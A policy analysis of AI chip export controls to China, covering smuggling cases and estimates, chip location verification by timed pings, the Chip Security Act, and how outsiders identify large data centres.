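Nvidia's output in 2026 is forecast to be about 200 times Huawei's, with memory accounting for a factor of 73 and Huawei's weaker logic for a factor of 2.7. By 2028 the gap is forecast to fall to about 100 times, with logic mattering almost as much as memory (factors of 9 and 11). The forecast depends on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which analysts expect to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028.

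Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei but wouldn't close its gap with Nvidia in computing power. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese firms could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

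These percentages matter more for limiting how many people and companies China's AI industry can serve than for keeping China from training one dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips at most. Huawei alone will make 880,000 H100-equivalents this year. The HBM chokepoint can make Chinese AI scarcer and more expensive, but a state can still find enough chips for one project if it gives that project priority.

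### Gallium and China's refineries

China also controls chokepoints and has used them. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that the electronics industry needs. After it banned exports of both to the United States in 2024, the price of gallium outside China rose sharply, according to Akimitsu. China suspended the ban in November 2025.

China has a near-monopoly in gallium because the last producers elsewhere stopped making it, not because its deposits are rare. Gallium has no ore of its own and occurs in small amounts in aluminium ore, which is common. Refiners recover it as a by-product when they turn that ore into alumina, the raw material for aluminium.

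Akimitsu finds a similar pattern in other minerals. China mines 69% of the world's rare earths but processes 90% of them. Most cobalt is mined in Congo, but China refines 79% of it. For every mineral with published reserves, geographic concentration is lowest for reserves and highest for refining. Akimitsu argues that governments can therefore undo this concentration, because they can build refineries but can't create deposits.

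The argument is right about the geology but leaves out why the other producers stopped. A new gallium plant would have to compete in a small market with a far larger Chinese industry, which could win back customers whenever China relaxed its controls. Private investors have good reason not to fund one unless a government guarantees a price or a buyer.

A stockpile is a cheaper defence. If each AI chip contains 50 cents' worth of gallium, a year's supply for all 5.9 million of Nvidia's chips would cost about $3 million. The whole industry would have to store much more because other electronics need gallium, but even a hundred times as much would cost $300 million. China's stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks would have cost about $3 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and it lasted about two years.

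## Counting AI chips and estimating how many are smuggled

AI chips are easy to count when they leave the factory but hard to follow after the first sale, even though each finished chip is worth tens of thousands of dollars and the server around it has a serial number. Nobody knows to within a factor of five how many of these chips smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025.

### From the factory to the user

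TSMC makes Nvidia's chips to order, so Nvidia knows how many exist. Companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus build the chips into servers. They sell the servers to final users, to cloud companies that rent out computing power, and to distributors that sell to smaller resellers.

AI chips are well documented up to the first buyer. The builder has a purchase order, serial numbers and shipping papers, and American rules require exporters to find out who will use the chips, as explained in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* by C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade. Later records belong to private companies in several countries. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed that exporters and owners notify BIS whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes hands. BIS had no register of these transfers at the time,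 according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

Tracking can also fail inside the United States, where a sale generally needs no export licence. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

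Smuggled chips often become visible again in China. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips under US export controls, so dealers advertise them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and CNAS found 132 listings on three online marketplaces. Outsiders can therefore see chips leaving the factory and chips for sale in China, but can rarely trace how they got there.

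### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China: Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors had not accused Supermicro itself, according to Fortune (2026).

In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the US Department of Justice alleges that three men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use, with false documents to support the story. The servers allegedly went to that company and then to China. When inspectors came to see the servers, the men allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas.

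The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often give that total as the size of the smuggling scheme. The indictment gives a firm figure for shipments to China only for a few weeks in spring 2025, when at least $510 million of servers went there. It also alleges that most of the rest went to China.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial is due in March 2027. Sun's plea establishes that he took part in a conspiracy, but not whether Liaw is guilty or the total number of servers.

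### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a much weaker case legally but almost as large. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and that Nvidia had found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at its sites. A nuclear inspector would recognise the sum:

136,000 received − 86,000 found = 50,000 unaccounted for

As with plutonium, a gap in the accounts doesn't prove theft, because some chips may have been in storage or in transit. In a letter to the Commerce Department summarising press reports, US senator Cotton (2025) wrote that American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. He also described near-empty offices and executives based mostly in China.

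The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singapore's police. The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) gives this timeline and announces no charges.

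Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full census would help a great deal if outsiders could check it. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but they are still investigating the company and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

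### What Nvidia could have known

Nvidia has repeatedly said that it obeys the export rules and can't see where hardware goes once it leaves authorised channels (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The second claim is believable when a small reseller passes on a few chips, but less convincing for very large orders. One broker told reporters that his $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Nvidia was also able to catalogue Megaspeed's servers when it tried.

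Nvidia earns money on a chip wherever it ends up, so outsiders need to check the company's assurances. In October 2026, American officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in its checks on customers, according to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Later that year, 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

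Prosecutors in Taiwan went further in August, when they charged nine people over the illegal sale of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). An employee's crime would not show that the company knew. The United States had charged neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

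### Epoch AI's two routes to a total

The most thorough public estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Every smuggled chip must leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each of these two points, in H100-equivalents, and combined the results. It counted only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese firms rent abroad.

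The diversion estimate starts from a list of known cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and the press. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together 89% of the total, and no court has yet ruled on the size of either. Epoch AI therefore discounts the list. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, assuming a median accuracy of 80%. Finally, it divides the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks journalists and investigators have detected.

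The resale route starts from the dealers in China:

smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of chips sold through dealers

Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024. It generally assumes that each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers. It allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked even the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China in that period.

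None of these inputs is known exactly, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

| Route | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
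| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is closer to the resale estimate, even though Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high totals, and averaging samples from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two estimates have different sources of error. But they share some evidence, since some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the interval.

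Epoch AI estimates that the known smuggling cases amount to about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which implies that China got roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own production. If another 660,000 were smuggled, they would make up about 35% of China's total (660,000 / (660,000 + 1,200,000)). At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up more than half of the total.

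### Dividing by a guess

The estimate of how many chips are smuggled depends most on the share of smuggling that has been detected, and there is very little evidence about that share. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, guided by estimates that authorities catch 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It gives the 90% range as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

Simple division shows how much depends on this figure:

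total = detected amount ÷ share detected

The middle column of the table below takes the known cases at face value, as 300,000 H100-equivalents. The last column first applies Epoch AI's discounts in a rough way, using the midpoints of its ranges for the two big cases:

(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

| Share detected | Total if all 300,000 are real | Total after the discounts |
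|---|---|---|
| 80% | 375,000 | 191,000 |
| 60% | 500,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 1.2 million | 612,000 |
| 10% | 3 million | 1.53 million |

The last column runs from 191,000 to 1.53 million, almost the same as the interval from Epoch AI's full simulation of the diversion route. Uncertainty about detection can therefore produce nearly the whole range by itself. The discrepancy between the main text and the note affects only the lower end.

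Tax evasion is a questionable comparison for chip smuggling, because tax authorities can learn how much evasion they usually miss by auditing people at random, and nobody does this with chip buyers. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling should be detected more often than other smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through earlier sales. That argument applies well to large schemes but poorly to a student who carries six chips home, which is one of the cases on Epoch AI's list.

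### Other estimates

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and said the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation covers smuggling by shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and by cloud companies that serve as fronts and buy large lots directly. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. The table gives the medians Epoch AI calculated from each model.

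| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer chips. The estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS, so an error in CNAS's assumptions about dealers would affect all three.

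In September, C4ADS (2026) counted only the chips it found in documents. It identified 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. At about $25,000 a chip, the price in two of the cases on Epoch AI's list, the shipments would contain about 540 chips. The two findings together are only about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate.

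This doesn't contradict the larger figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that were named in documents, and smugglers have good reason to leave the names out. Chinese institutions also often buy chips in large orders with many other products, which makes the chips harder to spot.

Even a documented purchase may not be evidence of recent smuggling. One state institute bought four A100 chips, which the United States has restricted since October 2022. Those chips could have entered China legally before then and stayed in a dealer's stock.

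### What China can buy legally

Frequent changes to the rules on legal sales also affect smuggling. China imported almost $18 billion of H20 chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025. By Epoch AI's count, these provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent. A smuggled H100 cost about $50,000 in the large deals that reporters uncovered, so it was cheaper for buyers who mainly wanted raw arithmetic. The H20 is better value for running models, which depends more on fast memory. The United States lifted the restriction that July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

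In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences to export the H200 to China case by case. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve sales faster. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

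Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that the same BIS official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants its companies to rely less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports.

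The last two figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 chips, so either most of the chips in Hong Kong were unsold stock or the reported number is too high. If the reported number is right, the Chinese government was holding back almost as much computing power as smugglers had brought in over two years. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, are more powerful than the H200, and smugglers are still their only suppliers in China.

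### Do the controls still bind?

Critics of the controls can cite Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers supplied a third of China's computing power. Chinese dealers and start-ups have told reporters that getting restricted chips is straightforward. CNAS also cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be surprising if China had a severe shortage.

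Supporters of the controls can answer that smuggled chips sell for one and a half to two times the normal price. If hardware makes up 70% of a system's cost, doubling the hardware price raises the total cost by 70%. Smuggling also looks small beside the legal market. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's stock, and a similar share of what Nvidia will make in 2026. Without controls, Chinese companies would surely have bought far more.

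Both sides have a good case because they are judging the controls against different goals. Like the limits on memory, the chip controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, but they have not kept it from a state that wants to train one dangerous model. xAI, an American developer, said it trained Grok 3 on a cluster of about 100,000 H100s, which it later expanded to about 200,000 chips and used for Grok 4. The low end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is larger than that, although the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers.

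The trend in smuggling is less clear. Epoch AI's figures imply that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025. But the temporary ban on the H20 explains part of that rise, and the authorities have since disrupted several large smuggling schemes.

### Who enforces the rules

BIS enforces the controls with little money. Its whole budget was $191 million when CNAS reported on it in 2025, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million. About $55 million of the $191 million went to enforcement, which covers every controlled good, not just chips. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three deals.

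The US Department of Justice says that it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that fines in all export-control cases are eighteen times what they were under the previous administration. The fines include $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay in a case about chipmaking tools, so the increase is a poor measure of action against chip smugglers. Conspiring to violate the export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. The authorities recently arrested the owner of a Californian technology company who is accused of smuggling $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

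In November 2026 BIS also began requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster, sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report them. An exporter would therefore need BIS's approval before selling to a company like Megaspeed, and BIS would have a record of each sale.

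Licensing still depends on accurate applications, and Japan and Norway approved the Toshiba and Kongsberg exports based on false information. BIS can inspect shipments after they arrive, but the replicas in the Supermicro case were allegedly meant to fool both the company's own auditors and government inspectors. Inspectors therefore have to check that the servers in a warehouse are the right ones and that they work, as well as count them. This is why CNAS wants chips that can verify their location.

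## Checking where a chip is after it is sold

In ping-based location verification, a trusted computer sends a message to a chip over the internet. Only the real chip can produce the correct reply, so the reply confirms which chip it is, and the time it takes to arrive shows the farthest away the chip could be. A fake server would fail this check even if it had a convincing label and serial number.

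### Timing a reply

Each advanced AI chip contains its own cryptographic key, a secret number that it can use to prove its identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a regulator could use this key to check a chip's location. A "landmark" server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number called a challenge and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends back the result. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Every challenge is new, so a recording of an old reply would fail the check.

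The message has to reach the chip and come back, so the distance *d* between server and chip has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Here *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km away.

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald gave the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If its reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. It might still be in Singapore or western Indonesia. Timing its replies to servers in other places would put the chip within a circle around each server, and it must be where the circles overlap.

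Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. Cables don't run straight, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign, so the radius is usually well above the true distance. The server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, but chips near a border remain hard to place. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the precision of pings relatively low. More servers would help, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

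### Faking the distance

Someone holding a smuggled chip can delay its reply to a location check, which makes the chip look farther away. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that this only widens the area where the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious. To make the chip look nearer, the holder would have to send a signal faster than light. GPS lacks this protection because a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites' weak signals.

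This guarantee depends on the value of *v*. Radio signals in air travel at almost 300,000 km a second, so a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away. A circle of that radius around Singapore stops well short of China. A regulator who wanted tighter circles might instead use the speed of ordinary internet traffic. If that were 100,000 km a second, the same reply would suggest a distance of 500 km, but a chip on an unusually direct line could be twice that far away. Avellar and Grunewald list fast private connections as one way to evade the check. They also warn that anyone who took over a landmark server could falsify the timings, so it matters a great deal who runs the servers.

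A thief could also copy a chip's key and use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), warn that people with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips instead by a hardware fingerprint, which is much harder to copy. The fingerprint comes from small physical differences that make each chip behave slightly differently from others of the same model.

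The proof of concept recognised up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. That is encouraging, but small tests can't show how well the method would work with millions of chips. If any two chips had a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking alike, a test of 20 chips would involve only 190 pairs and would probably reveal no lookalikes. Among a million chips, each would have about 100 lookalikes, any of which could be substituted for it.

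### Pings or inspectors

The most thorough comparison of pings with other methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its criteria are that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald rated several of the same methods for effectiveness. The table shows both sets of ratings, with CSET's three kinds of geolocation listed separately.

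| Method | How it works | CSET | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit and check the chips | Passes | High |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in chips on request | Fails | High |
| Video inspection | Inspectors watch over a video link | Fails | Medium |
| Inventory tools | Software keeps track of an owner's chips | Fails | Not rated |
| Geolocation by GPS | Satellites locate the chip | Fails | Not rated |
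| Geolocation by network | The chip's network connections suggest where it is | Fails | Not rated |
| Geolocation by ping | Servers time the chip's replies | Passes | High |

The two studies disagree most about mail-in inspections. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a place such as a US embassy. If a fraction *f* of an owner's chips is missing and BIS asks for *n* of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is about

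1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

About 37% of the chips at Megaspeed were unaccounted for, so ten random requests would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The burden on an honest owner would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 restricted Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

The arithmetic is attractive, but it holds only if the parcel contains the requested chip. Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn that an owner could put the requested serial number on another chip or send a replica. An owner could also fly a smuggled chip from Shenzhen to Singapore in an afternoon, well within the deadline. CSET's doubts about security therefore seem justified, at least until the staff who open the parcels can test a chip's key as well as read its label.

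CSET compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky assumption. But it comes from a model, and nobody has yet run a ping system at this scale against smugglers trying to defeat it. CSET says the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention, and it wants inspectors to follow up the leads that pings produce.

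Pings are cheap because covering another chip costs almost nothing. Avellar and Grunewald cite *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to write and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Even the highest figure comes to about $2 for each of the 5.9 million AI chips Nvidia will make in 2026. CSET more cautiously calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The IAPS estimates don't include the cost of investigating alarms. BIS would probably do much of that work, and the Trump administration has asked Congress to give the agency $450 million for 2027.

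A regulator also needs a list of where each chip is supposed to be. Without one, it can't tell whether a chip that replies from near Singapore should be there. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after several resales, and having an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does some of this, now called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional way for customers to monitor their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses data sent by the servers and delays in communication to check whether chips are at authorised locations. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate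 which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due before Congress, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed into BIS audits and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites in person.

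This requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed, but it might not apply to one that claimed to be buying servers for its own use, as the company in the Supermicro case allegedly did. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. That is less than 2% of the number Nvidia will make this year.

Nvidia also runs the system itself, which creates the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid by using an independent operator. But Nvidia can act without a new law, and its customers have a strong reason to cooperate. A sales executive at one reseller told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approved for chips.

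### The Chip Security Act

Some members of Congress want to require location checks by law. Eight members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* proposed adding it to the annual defence bill, but the bill did not become law that year. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version.

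Rehman (2026) quotes the main provision of that version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be a ping system, periodic inspections, or statements from the companies themselves. The department chooses, and one mechanism is enough, so the Act could come fully into force without a ping system.

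Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. An owner with notice could move things around before the inspectors came. The replicas in the Supermicro case suggest this is a practical worry.

Rehman also thinks a year is too long. If the Act became law in January 2027, the requirement might not start until January 2028, although the department could move faster. But technical estimates differ on whether a year is enough time to set up pings. Avellar and Grunewald think a system could be running in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that it would take two to four years.

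In early December 2026 the Senate was still considering whether to include the Act and two other chip-security bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills that members of his committee wanted in the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators were expected to release the final text later that month.

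Under the Chip Security Act, American officials could learn that a chip was in Shenzhen, for example, but they could not switch it off. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was planning a bill that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. But the Act, which he co-sponsors, says it does not require a "kill switch" or a geographic lock, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out.

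### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had apparently been more confident in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that when he raised technical safeguards with its representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

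Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is weak evidence, but other evidence supports him. Researchers have built a basic version of the check for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for the newer Blackwell chips. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). It is therefore hard to defend calling the check infeasible. It is fairer to call it untested, because Alphabet runs its own data centres and has no reason to deceive itself, whereas a regulator would be relying on replies from machines that other people control.

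John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, raised a commercial objection in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025). He said compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to keep America ahead in AI. Foreign buyers who distrust the tracking might look for another supplier. They would have trouble finding one now because Huawei makes so few chips, but the risk will grow if Chinese chips become better and more plentiful.

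Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors" and "spyware" in its chips. A simple ping reveals little, since timing a signed reply exposes nothing about the customer's work. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on a server's condition, so customers who worry about privacy have more reason to object to it, especially if Nvidia keeps the data.

### Old chips and silent chips

Location checks are least useful for the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken into China. A software update could add the checks to some older chips, but the holder of a smuggled chip has no reason to install it. An owner might also try to restore an earlier version of the software, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the H100's protection against this is probably not secure enough.

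A regulator who pings a chip to check its location will get no response if the chip is still in its box or its owner keeps it off the internet. A smuggler can therefore divert a chip before anyone plugs it in, and an owner can train a model on a cluster that has no outside connection.

A chip's silence can still be a useful lead. Suppose a register lists a million chips, of which 5,000 have been smuggled and are silent. Suppose also that 2% of the rest are silent at any moment because they are broken, in storage or switched off. That adds 19,900 silent chips that were not smuggled, so an investigator who picked a silent chip at random would find a smuggled one about 20% of the time, compared with 0.5% when picking from the whole register. The odds improve further if many of one customer's chips go silent together, since breakdowns rarely affect a thousand machines at once. Smugglers could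 avoid this pattern by spreading the missing chips across many small buyers, but that would take time and money.

CSET says that location checks can generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. Feldgoise thinks the added costs would deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much.

Even with a perfect system, a regulator would learn only where a chip is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would reply to a ping the same way in both cases. Daily pings could have confirmed that the servers Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites stayed there, but not who was renting them.

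## Data centres, electricity and rented computing power

Chips are small and easy to move, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them running together, and a site that can run so many is hard to disguise. Outsiders have become good at finding such sites but are much worse at finding out who uses the chips inside. This matters because a company that can't import advanced chips may be able to rent them in another country.

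### What a large cluster gives away

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large cluster needs extensive cooling as well as a large power supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling units with fans stand on the roof or around the building. Rows of diesel generators beside it provide backup power. There is also a substation nearby, because even sites that start with their own power plant nearly always get a grid connection eventually.

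The search for a data centre usually begins with a news story or a company announcement. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite pictures of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it, which matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Permits give details that pictures can't show. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup generators pollute the air, and the permit includes the number and size of the generators.

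From the cooling equipment, Epoch AI estimates how much power the computers draw (the IT power) and how much the whole site needs:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's power to the computers' power. Epoch AI usually assumes a PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for others. For example, 100 cooling units that each remove 1.2 megawatts of heat, with a cooling overhead of 1.2, imply 100 megawatts of IT power and up to 140 megawatts for the site. At about 1.25 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, that site could run 80,000 H100s.

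Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google site in Omaha and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its estimates elsewhere were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference values. It expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity about 80% of the time. It also made a large mistake at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, estimating 1.5 gigawatts before it realised that it had misidentified the type of cooling.

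### The largest sites

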